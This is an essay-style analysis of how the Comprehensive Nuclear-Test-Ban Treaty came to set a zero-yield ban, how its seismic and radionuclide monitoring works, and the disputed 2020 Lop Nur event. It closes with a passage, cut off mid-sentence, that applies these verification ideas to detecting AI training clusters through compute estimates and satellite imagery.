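On 11 May 1995, the conference extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. The same package of decisions called for a test ban no later than 1996 and for the nuclear powers to exercise "utmost restraint" until then. Four days later, China exploded a bomb of roughly 100 kilotons. In June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight tests in the South Pacific. That month the American defense secretary, William Perry, confirmed that the administration was considering permitted yields from zero to several hundred tons. Many governments felt the nuclear powers had obtained the extension under false pretences.

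Perry's department and the Joint Chiefs wanted a limit of 500 tons. Robert Bell, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, reportedly supported it as a way to end the dispute among the five. Bell later told reporters that the Pentagon had not asked for regular tests. It wanted the option to test for about ten years, until new laboratory facilities were ready, in case a serious fault appeared in an important type of warhead. The laboratories would need to test a redesigned replacement at about 500 tons to be confident in it.

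Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, was responsible for the laboratories and opposed the idea. She had commissioned a study from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. In Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, fourteen experts reviewed each type of warhead that the United States planned to keep and asked what tests below a kiloton would add. They published their conclusions on 4 August, at four levels of testing:

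- Hydronuclear experiments up to four pounds could at best reconfirm the safety of warheads, and the existing stockpile did not need this.
- Tests up to 100 tons would give a partial and possibly misleading indication of how a warhead would perform.
- Tests up to 500 tons could add to confidence, but only if they continued indefinitely, because warheads would go on ageing and factories would change how they made replacement parts. This would amount to "remaking a CTBT into a threshold test ban treaty".
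- A fault serious enough to require testing might need more than 10 kilotons, which none of the proposed exemptions allowed.

The study's third conclusion undermined the Pentagon's case for a ten-year allowance. The fourth suggested that 500 tons might be too little in the kind of emergency that worried the Pentagon. Drell and colleagues recommended that the United States rely on the standard treaty clause that lets a country withdraw when its supreme national interests are at stake. Critics, including the Heritage Foundation in *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, emphasised that the experts had conceded some value to tests below a kiloton. But the experts gave such tests a lower priority than maintaining the warheads and widening the margin between the lowest yield expected from a warhead's first stage and the lowest yield the warhead needed from it, both of which the United States could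 do without testing.

France moved first. On 10 August its ambassador told the Conference on Disarmament that France wanted a "truly comprehensive prohibition". According to the Acronym Institute, it was at first unclear whether this ruled out experiments of a few kilograms, and France confirmed on 16 August that it did. But Johnson reports that a French spokesman had already said "zero" in a radio interview on 9 August.

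On 11 August Clinton announced that he would seek a "true zero yield" ban. He said he was "convinced this decision will speed the negotiations", according to the White House's *Statement by the President* (1995). In a longer statement that Bell read out the same day, Clinton acknowledged that American monitoring systems "will not detect with high confidence very low-yield tests". He promised more research on monitoring but did not make the decision depend on its success.

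Bell explained the decision largely on diplomatic grounds. The administration had concluded that "the prospects of negotiating a 500-ton CTB were very remote". To deal with the Pentagon's emergency instead, Clinton said he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test if his officials could no longer certify a critical type of warhead. He also promised to fund the laboratories and maintain a basic ability to resume testing. Bell said that all the national security agencies had recommended the decision.

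Johnson gives more credit to public pressure. Campaigners sent the White House and the Energy Department more than 35,000 letters and messages in under two months, 137 members of Congress signed letters supporting a zero limit, and consumers in several countries boycotted French wine. Johnson had campaigned against testing for Greenpeace, so she had reason to think such efforts mattered. Her account is compatible with Bell's, because the protests were one reason a 500-ton treaty had become so hard to negotiate.

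Britain, which depended on the American test site in Nevada, followed in September. In October Clinton announced, with the Russian president Boris Yeltsin beside him, that both men supported zero, but Russia did not formally accept it in Geneva until 14 May 1996. In March China had dropped its demand for an explicit reference to nuclear energy, saying that a common understanding now existed. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all linked their acceptance to a right to withdraw if they lost confidence in their weapons.

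### The case for zero

Only a limit of zero let the five nuclear powers avoid bargaining over a number. The American limit of four pounds was of little use to Russia or France, and a limit high enough for them would have allowed tests that most other governments considered nuclear explosions. China would not accept the American definition of zero. After the summer of 1995, countries without nuclear weapons would not accept any threshold, and each member of the conference had a veto. *20 years since Clinton announced a true zero-yield CTBT* (CTBTO, 2015) recalls that Clinton's decision to back zero was seen as crucial to finishing the treaty on time.

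There was also a technical argument against a small number. Like the 1974 cap, it would have depended on yield estimates, which become harder as explosions get smaller. The relation for the main Soviet test site given earlier, m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y), was not designed for such tiny yields, but it gives an idea of the problem:

| Proposed limit | Yield in kilotons | Approximate magnitude |
|---|---|---|
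| 500 tons | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| 10 tons | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| 45 kilograms | 0.000045 | 1.2 |
| 1.8 kilograms | 0.0000018 | 0.1 |

A distant station could not record the last of these, let alone show that the yield was two kilograms and not twenty. Even with nearby seismographs this would be difficult, because the chemical explosive that drives the experiment also shakes the ground.

A limit of zero avoided that problem for inspectors, because clear evidence of a nuclear explosion would prove a violation. Under a 10-ton limit, the same evidence might be consistent with a legal test.

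Low thresholds could in principle have been monitored. Drell and colleagues thought that instruments at the test site could take the necessary measurements without revealing secret bomb designs, though they had not studied this in detail. But governments would have had to negotiate access to each permitted experiment. According to Cochran and Paine, none of the five nuclear powers had worked out how to do this, even though, among themselves, all but China were openly defending some exemption.

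The other main argument was that permitted tests would help hide forbidden ones. For safety, the United States conducted hydronuclear experiments underground at its test site, and preparations for them could look much like preparations for a larger explosion. If four-pound experiments were legal, digging and drilling at the site would be routine, and a satellite image of them would prove little. Laboratories could also use small tests to prepare new designs for use if their government left the treaty. Non-aligned governments objected that an allowance for tests would legitimize the testing the treaty was supposed to end.

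Governments could draw opposite conclusions from the difficulty of monitoring. In 1994, Johnson writes, some cited the problems of verifying very low yields as a reason to leave hydronuclear experiments out of the ban. From January 1995, although the instruments had not changed, opponents of the experiments cited the same problems as a reason to ban them. A government that wanted every rule to be enforceable could argue for permitting whatever it could not detect, while one that wanted a clear prohibition could argue that permitted activities might hide something worse.

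### The case against zero

Remote instruments cannot verify a limit of zero either, so a secret four-pound explosion would be no easier to catch under it. Cochran and Paine admitted that a ban on hydronuclear experiments would be hard to verify, but said the problem did not differ in kind from verifying the ban most governments already wanted on somewhat larger explosions. Although they advocated zero, their own draft treaty text included an optional phrase permitting nuclear releases up to "X grams".

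Supporters answered that a treaty could deter tests that monitors might miss. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright acknowledged to the Senate in 1999 that some low-yield tests might go undetected, but said the treaty would improve the chance of detecting them and so deter them (State Department 1999). This is plausible for tests near the limit of detection, but less so for an experiment with a yield of a few pounds, which a government could expect to hide even from a much better network.

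The second objection is that an unverifiable rule restrains governments that obey it more than governments that do not. The American working group had raised this worry in 1977. It thought the Soviets were better able to organise secret tests of a few kilotons, which would help keep their designers in practice while American skills declined. American officials later accused Russia of very small tests, which Russia denied.

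How much this matters depends on what a cheat could gain. If Drell and colleagues were right, the United States lost little by giving up four-pound experiments, and a rival with good test records would gain little from doing them secretly. Secret tests are a more serious concern at tens or hundreds of tons, where Cochran and Paine thought they could help develop new weapons. But a four-pound allowance would not have protected the United States against a rival who secretly tested at 100 tons. To match such tests openly, the United States would have needed a much higher threshold, which would have meant giving up a comprehensive ban.

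### A ban on explosions, without a definition

Article I of the treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but it does not mention zero, and the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The drafters borrowed the phrase from the 1963 treaty. Australia proposed the wording in March 1995, five months before Clinton chose zero, and Britain endorsed it in April while still protecting its right to small experiments. The nuclear powers could then read it as permitting explosions of a few pounds or more. When they later accepted zero, they kept the wording and announced a stricter interpretation.

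The Americans had decided at the start of the talks not to seek a definition. *Article I*, part of the government's official analysis of the treaty, says a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. Clinton sent the Senate an article-by-article analysis with the treaty in September 1997 (White House, *Letter of Transmittal*, 1997).

India's attempt at a definition ran into several problems. In June 1995 it proposed to ban any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing or assembling nuclear material with chemical explosives "or other means". Other governments pointed out that this might prohibit laser fusion experiments, which use lasers to compress tiny pellets of fuel and which India itself wanted to carry out. India later inserted the word "rapid" to protect civil uses, but the other governments were still not satisfied. The nuclear powers also complained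 that the wording would outlaw the use of nuclear weapons in war, a subject they refused to discuss in a treaty about testing.

Defining the term by yield would have raised a different problem. A limit in grams or pounds would have made the text a threshold treaty, and the five would have had to bargain over the number again. Leaving the term undefined allowed all of them to accept the same sentence, but anyone who wanted to know how strict it was had to consult statements by presidents and ambassadors.

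Those statements differed. Britain said in September 1995 that the treaty should permit no test explosion involving "any release of nuclear energy, no matter how small". According to the American analysis, Article I prohibits only nuclear explosions, and some activities may release nuclear energy without being explosions. Nuclear reactors, for example, release a great deal of energy, and nobody thought the treaty banned them. Weapons experiments that release a tiny amount are harder to classify. Russia told the conference that the ban would apply "without any 'thresholds'", but this did not settle which experiments counted as explosions.

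Germany and Sweden had also wanted to ban preparations for a test, so that other countries could object before an explosion. Opponents said preparations were hard to define and costly to verify, and the United States also wanted to keep its Nevada site ready in case it ever left the treaty. The proposal failed, so a country may drill a shaft and install equipment without violating Article I.

### Subcritical experiments

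In a subcritical experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to put nuclear material under high pressure in conditions where no self-sustaining chain reaction can occur. Some atoms may still split, so the experiment may release a trace of nuclear energy. Drell and colleagues considered these experiments useful for understanding how weapon materials behave and recommended that the treaty allow them. The American government adopted that view. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, it argues that an experiment that cannot produce a self-sustaining chain reaction does not violate the ban.

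This rule set the limit at a physical event, the start of a self-sustaining chain reaction (criticality), which avoided the need to choose a permitted yield. It forbids hydronuclear experiments that reach criticality, even if they yield less than a pound. The rule also suited the Americans, who expected to learn a good deal from subcritical experiments and had decided they could do without hydronuclear ones.

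Late in 1995, the US Department of Energy announced that it would begin subcritical experiments in Nevada the following June. Johnson reports that the announcement was so clumsy that some people in Washington suspected opponents of trying to sabotage the treaty. Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticised the plans in Geneva. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that the 1963 treaty had driven testing underground and that the new treaty should not drive it into the laboratories of countries that could afford them.

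Indonesia had proposed banning all weapon testing, explosive or not, which would have covered subcritical experiments and perhaps computer simulation. It withdrew the proposal in February 1996 in favour of the Australian text. Iran included language similar to Indonesia's in a model treaty that month, but no government adopted it. The final wording covered only explosions. By then the American interpretation was public, and governments that disliked the experiments had failed to get them prohibited.

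India and others tried instead to have the preamble name an end to the development of nuclear weapons as an aim of the treaty. France, Britain and the United States refused, but reluctantly agreed that the preamble could describe constraints on development as a consequence of the ban, according to the Acronym Institute. Russia has reportedly carried out its own subcritical experiments since 1998.

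## How is a ban at zero checked when very small explosions cannot be seen?

The comprehensive ban covers even the smallest self-sustaining chain reaction, but its monitoring network can confidently identify only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Foreign intelligence agencies, leaks of radioactive gas or closer analysis of the seismic record could still expose a smaller test. If the treaty ever enters into force, inspectors could also expose one.

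### Twenty years of rehearsal

The negotiators of the 1990s had much more evidence than the Geneva experts of 1958, who had to design a monitoring network using data from a single underground explosion. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva had created a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool their seismic data. Its members kept to technical questions, so they could continue working even when their governments were not negotiating a ban.

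The group organised three large trials. In 1984 seismologists in several dozen countries measured the arrival times and sizes of waves at their own stations, then exchanged the measurements over the weather services' telecommunications network. Such measurements are enough to locate a clear event, but re-examining a doubtful one requires the recording. In the second trial, in 1991, the participants therefore also exchanged recordings, through four experimental data centres. The third trial began in January 1995, while diplomats were still arguing about hydronuclear experiments. A core set of stations sent data continuously to a prototype centre near Washington, whose staff requested recordings from other stations when they needed more data to clarify an event. The treaty adopted this division, calling the core stations primary and the others auxiliary.

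### Four kinds of station

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the International Monitoring System, which grew out of these trials and uses four technologies.

| Technology | Stations planned | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Waves through the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air, too low for people to hear |
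| Radionuclide | 80, with 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, radioactive xenon gas |

By February 2026, the CTBTO (2026) had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities. It certified another, an infrasound station in Antarctica, on 5 October, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. Stations must be online at least 98 percent of the time, so engineers shipped in about three tonnes of batteries to keep this one running on solar power.

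The seismic stations matter most for underground tests, but nobody can tell from a seismogram alone whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. Radioactive debris can confirm that an explosion was nuclear, though a well-sealed test may release very little of it.

### How a signal becomes an event

Seismic stations send their recordings to the International Data Centre in Vienna. As Kitov (2026) describes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, software then divides the average ground motion over a short window by the average over a longer one. If the ratio passes a set value, the software registers the possible arrival of a signal. This works for signals of any shape, but a signal much weaker than the background noise hardly changes the ratio.

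To detect weaker signals, analysts commonly filter out frequencies in which noise dominates, or add together the recordings from an array, a group of instruments spread over a few hundred metres to tens of kilometres. With *n* instruments, the signal-to-noise ratio improves by up to √n. An array of 16 can therefore detect signals up to four times weaker than a single instrument can, though in practice the gain is somewhat smaller.

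A single arrival gives little information about where the waves came from, so the software searches for a place and time of origin that would explain the arrival times at several stations. Analysts then review the results. About 60 percent of the events in the final bulletin start from this automatic list. Analysts find the rest in other ways, including searching from scratch.

The data centre can screen out clearly natural events, such as very deep earthquakes. But under the treaty, member states rather than the organisation judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

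### What the 500-tonne limit means

Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, said on 17 February 2026 that the system could identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. Eleven days earlier, in another statement from the CTBTO (2026), he had used the same figure for detection and said it was about 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It makes more sense as the limit for identification, because the network sometimes detects much smaller events, including the two at the centre of the dispute over China.

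The Kazakhstan relation given earlier puts 500 tonnes at a magnitude of about 4.2. Kitov's analysis of more than 5,000 events in a region that includes western China gives a similar result. Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a fairly regular way, so one can estimate how many the bulletin should contain at each magnitude. It contains too few below about magnitude 4.0, which is about 250 tonnes by the same relation, and the shortfall grows as the magnitude falls.

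Many of the missing events are still in the recordings. Seismologists find them by sliding the recording of a known event along the new data and looking for a stretch with the same shape. Under favourable conditions, this can reveal a signal one-tenth the amplitude of the noise. Kitov reports that events found this way and reviewed by analysts could have added 50 to 70 percent to the official bulletin. The method needs an earlier event close to the new one, so it is particularly useful at old test sites. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2020 report by two researchers at the Livermore weapons laboratory, who thought the method might allow the monitoring system to detect explosions of a few tons or less at such sites.

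A government planning a secret test cannot count on escaping detection by keeping the yield below 500 tonnes, because the detection limit varies from place to place and the government cannot know how closely others will examine the data afterwards.

### How much could a cavity hide?

Since 1959, opponents of a complete ban have pointed to decoupling, the muffling of an explosion in a large cavity. The best evidence on its limits comes from a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which Liang summarises. The largest reduction on record made an explosion in a salt dome look 70 times smaller than it was. The academy expected a cavity in rock to reduce the apparent size by a factor of only 20 to 40. Kitov reports a factor of only about 5 to 10 in some experiments with chemical explosives in less suitable cavities.

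If muffling reduced the seismic signal by a factor of 20 to 40 at every size, an explosion of 10 to 20 kilotons could look like one of 500 tonnes. But this calculation extends results from small experiments to much larger explosions, and it assumes that everything goes right for the tester. The academy thought that uncertainty about the actual reduction would be a difficult technical problem for the tester. A government could not rehearse without risking detection, and seismologists might detect the explosion if the muffling worked less well than hoped or the bomb's yield was higher than expected.

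A seismically quiet test can also be detected in other ways. Radioactive gas may seep through cracks in the rock, and Kitov thinks a leaking test would be easy to detect however weak its seismic signal. Satellites can photograph excavation work, though the treaty permits preparations. The Americans who ran the salt-dome experiment in the 1960s did not have to hide leaks or excavation, because they used a cavity created by an earlier nuclear explosion and were not trying to keep the test secret.

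The United States is still studying how to detect decoupled explosions. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada for this purpose. The NNSA (2026) said its scientists had released radioactive tracers and taken measurements with seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and gas samplers. They will use the data to check their models and improve their detection software. The announcement did not include the size of the charge or any results, so the experiment has not yet changed the published estimates.

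### Inspections that nobody can order

The treaty allows inspectors to visit the site of a suspicious event. They could look for disturbed ground, record aftershocks and sample the air and soil for radioactive gases. But at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve an inspection, and that council will not exist until the treaty enters into force.

Entry into force has become less likely since the 1990s. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position. The withdrawal raised the number of missing ratifications from eight to nine. Russia remains a signatory, and its stations are still part of the network. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) reproduces a statement in which campaign groups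 argue that all 187 signatories are still legally bound to respect the treaty's object and purpose. The five recognised nuclear powers declared in 2016 that a nuclear test would defeat that purpose. Even on this reading, a signatory does not have to admit inspectors.

The monitoring network can operate because governments agreed to build and fund it before the treaty enters into force. They made no such arrangement for compulsory inspections, so the inspections meant to investigate small, ambiguous events are not available.

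### Accusations against Russia

The first accusations came before the treaty opened for signature. *Nuclear Weapons*, a briefing for Congress (Medalia 2001), traces them through press reports. In March 1996 the *Washington Times* reported that Russia might have tested a small device that January at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. The Clinton administration later decided the event had been an earthquake.

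In August 1997 more than 40 stations recorded another event in the area, and American officials again suspected a test. Within three months a panel of outside experts told the CIA that the event had clearly occurred under the Kara Sea and was unrelated to activity at the test site. The CIA and the White House dropped the claim.

Both critics and supporters of the treaty thought the episode proved their point. The Center for Security Policy, a conservative group in Washington, argued that the uncertainty about small events would let Russia test in secret. Supporters pointed to the number of stations that had recorded a very small event. They had the stronger argument about the 1997 event, because the recordings cleared Russia. But the supporters had little to say about explosions too small for any distant station to record.

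Later accusations were mostly about such explosions. By 2001, according to a *New York Times* report that Medalia cites, American intelligence experts were bitterly divided over whether Russia was conducting hydronuclear experiments, with yields that could be as low as pounds or even grams of TNT. Both sides thought Russia was doing more than it admitted. The accusation reportedly rested on intelligence sources, and seismologists could neither support nor refute it.

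Russia acknowledged a series of subcritical experiments at Novaya Zemlya, which it considered legal, but denied conducting any nuclear tests. It also rejected a report in May 2002 that it was preparing to resume nuclear testing (Medalia, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2005). Preparations for subcritical and hydronuclear experiments can look alike from a satellite, so the American and Russian governments could interpret the same activity differently. The Clinton administration and Russia tried to address this problem by negotiating over advance notice of subcritical experiments and visits by American experts to the test site.

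The charge has continued since those talks. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, repeated an earlier American assessment that Russia had conducted "supercritical nuclear weapons tests", meaning tests with a growing chain reaction. He gave no dates or yields that outside scientists could check.

### 22 June 2020

The accusation against China is more specific. In a 2019 report, the State Department said that China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before, but it did not accuse China of violating the ban. DiNanno (2026) made that accusation in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*. He told the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, had prepared for tests in the hundreds of tons, and had used decoupling to conceal its activities.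 He dated one test to 22 June 2020 but did not give its yield.

Floyd replied the same day that the monitoring system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave a time of 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and a magnitude of about 2.75. Floyd then confirmed that the system had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. He said they were far below 500 tonnes and that these data alone could not establish their cause.

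The two events were about 60 kilometres apart, according to Floyd's approximate coordinates. The Japan Institute of International Affairs pointed out that both were well over 100 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur (JIIA, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, 2026). A test is less likely if those locations are accurate, but such weak signals are hard to locate. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, found a signal from the Lop Nur region but warned that it could not locate it precisely.

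Yeaw was confident that the signal came from a single explosion, but Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's work on test-ban verification, was not. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Dando agreed that the balance between different kinds of wave was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak, he had it from only one station, and an earthquake can produce a similar pattern when observed from a single direction. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

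The argument about yield has a similar weakness. NORSAR estimated that the signal was equivalent to between 3 and 15 tonnes. The Kazakhstan relation, though nobody designed it for events this small, turns Yeaw's magnitude of 2.75 into about 5 tonnes, which is within that range. Both figures assume an explosion in close contact with the rock. If it was decoupled, one has to multiply by an unknown factor:

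| Assumption about the explosion | Yield that would fit the signal |
|---|---|
| No decoupling | 3 to 15 tonnes |
| Cavity in rock, factor of 20 to 40 | 60 to 600 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt, factor of 70 | 210 to 1,050 tonnes |

China's earlier tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, so the last row probably does not apply. The second row shows that a test in the hundreds of tons could have produced this signal. A mining blast of a few tonnes or a small earthquake might also have produced it, so this is not evidence that a test took place.

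Such events are common in that part of China. Kitov compared three days of recordings around 22 June 2020 with those of known events. His search covered a much larger area than the test site and found 30 candidate events that analysts had yet to review. Twenty fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggested mining and other industrial work. He did not know the time of the alleged test, so he could not tell which candidate, if any, it was. The only event in the official bulletin for the area that day had a magnitude of 3.87 and came 80 minutes after the alleged test. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, also judged an event at that time too far from the test site to be relevant (*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*). It found no seismic event at Lop Nur itself in the databases it searched.

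China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was looking for an excuse to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned the announcement just before he accused China. That is a reason to examine the accusation carefully, but it could still be true even if the United States had a motive for making it. Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, argued that Floyd's first statement fully demonstrated China's innocence (China’s Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026)), but the statement did not show this because the monitoring system cannot rule out an explosion well below 500 tonnes.

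The public evidence does not prove the accusation, though the American government may have intelligence that it has not released. The German research institute SWP also found the seismic evidence inconclusive in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, but complained that China had not explained the event convincingly or responded to calls for more openness about its nuclear forces. It advised the German government to take the possibility of a test seriously. In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials had been raising their doubts with China in confidential talks (Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026)).

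An inspection might have helped if someone had requested one in the summer of 2020. Two of the most revealing gases from a nuclear explosion, xenon-133 and argon-37, lose half their radioactivity in about 5 and 35 days, so little of either would have been left when the United States made its accusation public more than five years later. The treaty also does not allow an inspection area to stretch more than 50 kilometres in any direction, so one area could not have covered both positions that Floyd gave.

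### Two standards for good enough

Whether this monitoring is adequate depends on the standard. A strict standard requires it to catch every violation, while a more lenient one requires it to catch those that would matter militarily, early enough for other countries to respond. The lenient standard has a long history in arms control. In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that once a violation is discovered, its political and military consequences are what matter. DiNanno quoted that argument with approval in his speech accusing China.

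The US Senate gave itself little time to decide between the standards in October 1999. On 30 September Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, proposed a debate and vote. Three days later the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. At very low yields, the agency could not reliably distinguish a nuclear test from a chemical explosion or natural seismic activity. The committees held three days of hearings. Six former defense secretaries urged the Senate to reject the treaty, while 32 Nobel laureates in physics urged approval. By then it was clear that the treaty would fail, and 62 senators asked to postpone the vote, but a few others objected. On 13 October the Senate voted 48 in favour and 51 against, with one senator voting present, short of the two-thirds needed for approval.

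Lott had earlier called the treaty "unverifiable". The CIA's assessment was enough to prove him right by the strict standard, but that standard would rule out any complete ban, however good the monitoring. A senator who applied it consistently would have had to prefer either no limit or a threshold, and a high threshold if he also took decoupling seriously.

Supporters such as Secretary of State Albright relied on deterrence instead. They focused on what a country could gain from the tests it could hide. In 2002, too late for the vote, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that America's adversaries could not significantly advance their nuclear weapons through tests below the detection limit.

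The academy's 2012 report, however, said that explosions under 100 tons could be useful for safety tests and for developing simple low-yield weapons. Between 100 tons and 1 kiloton, a country could pursue better designs and test compact weapons. Part of that range is below 500 tonnes, and decoupling might hide the rest. The two reports do not quite contradict each other, because a test can be useful without changing the military balance. But the lenient standard leaves room for disagreement about how much usefulness is acceptable.

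It could even have counted against the treaty in 1999. The *Post* also reported a military intelligence assessment that Russia had been testing to develop a low-yield battlefield weapon central to a new military doctrine. If that was correct, small tests mattered militarily, and the United States could not monitor them. A senator could have reached Lott's verdict without expecting the network to detect everything.

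By the strict standard, the monitoring system failed in 2020 as soon as it recorded a signal that nobody could explain. Whether it failed by the lenient standard depends on the yield. An explosion of 5 tonnes would have been of limited military use, while one of 500 tonnes could have helped China develop new warheads. Decoupling makes the yield hard to determine. A single test is also less worrying than a series, and each further test would give seismologists another chance to detect the testing.

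The Senate's concerns went beyond monitoring. The directors of the three weapons laboratories were unsure how well they could maintain American warheads without testing, and a perfect monitoring network would not have resolved that doubt. Rejecting the treaty preserved the right of the United States to resume testing, but it did not make small Russian tests any easier to detect, and it helped keep the treaty's inspections unavailable.

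### Thirty years without large tests

According to Medalia, the five recognised nuclear powers conducted 2,045 known tests between 1945 and 1996, or about 40 a year. None has openly tested since the treaty opened for signature, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have announced 17 explosions between them. Seismologists doubt that all of the Indian and Pakistani explosions took place. The monitoring system detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, in 2006, when the network was far from complete.

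Not all of this is due to the treaty. Three of the five had already suspended testing when the negotiations began. The Cold War was over, and the countries with the most testing experience could rely more on old test data, computers and laboratory experiments. But India and Pakistan, which never signed the treaty, also declared moratoria after their 1998 tests and have kept to them. This suggests that the expectation against testing has some influence even on countries outside the treaty.

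In their May 2026 statement, the campaign groups credit the ban with impeding new and more advanced warhead designs. The evidence for this is strongest for designs that need tests of several kilotons or more, which would be very hard to hide, and weaker for designs that a country could develop with tests of a few hundred tons.

At those lower yields, the ban has mainly affected what governments are willing to defend in public. If the treaty had set the 500-ton threshold that the Pentagon wanted in 1995, China could have answered the American accusation by saying that a test of that size was legal. Instead, it denied that any test had taken place.

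## What can outsiders see of an AI training run?

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground whether or not the tester wants it to. A training run produces no comparable signal, so outsiders have to look for the specialised chips, building, electricity, cooling and staff it needs. The three tasks of test-ban monitoring still apply. Detection means finding the cluster, a group of chips connected to work together. Identification means telling training apart from the other work a cluster can do. Yield estimation becomes estimating how much compute a run used.

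### Chips, speed, utilisation and time

Training compute is the product of four quantities:

compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' maximum speed that a run achieves. It is usually well below 1, partly because chips must wait for data from one another.

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about the speed of an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, the cluster does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4). A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

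The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and hardware, is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and would have taken this cluster nearly five months. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extrapolating that trend suggests that the largest runs of 2026 used more than 10²⁷ FLOP.

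At the other extreme, 16 such chips at full utilisation do 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and would take about two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. At a more realistic 40 percent utilisation, they would take almost five years. Using 8-bit numbers, as most frontier training now does, would roughly halve these times on H100s.

A nuclear test far above a threshold produces a large signal because the bomb releases its energy all at once, but a training run accumulates compute over time, so a cluster too small to notice can pass any threshold if it runs for long enough. A detection limit in FLOP is therefore of little use unless it also specifies the length of the run.

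Developers do have a reason to stop. If a run takes too long, a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of methods + growth rate of spending)

*T* is about four and a half months at current growth rates, and about two years at the slower rates Rahman assumes under a strict international agreement. An agreement that slowed AI progress would therefore give a hidden cluster more time to do worthwhile work.

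### Finding a cluster from above

Large clusters are easy to spot. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by the combination of cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that, roughly how much power its computers use. They then calculate the number of chips from the power and the probable type of chip.

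At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave almost exactly the same capacity. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, though they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

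Epoch expects 80 percent of its estimates of the electrical power capacity of a site's computers to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 95 percent should be within a factor of about 1.7. Seismologists could do only slightly better at an uncalibrated Soviet site, but they were estimating the yield itself. To get from power capacity to the amount of computation in a training run, analysts still have to guess which chips were used, how heavily and for how long.

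On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States, and it omits many data centres below 100 megawatts. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better than a small institute working mostly from public sources, but few of the companies in the database were trying to hide.

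Satellite images can also help check owners' claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with company announcements and found inconsistencies. Thermal images can help establish whether a site is running. SatVu, which sells such images, told DataCentreNews UK that its images have a resolution of 3.5 metres and can be taken day or night. But heat alone doesn't establish that a site is used for AI, because cryptocurrency mines also give off heat.

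Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents (enough hardware to match 10,000 H100s). They rely on a single study, in which a computer program examined satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below, of which there were only four. The physical explanation, which is that smaller clusters need only ordinary-looking cooling equipment, is more convincing than the size of the sample:

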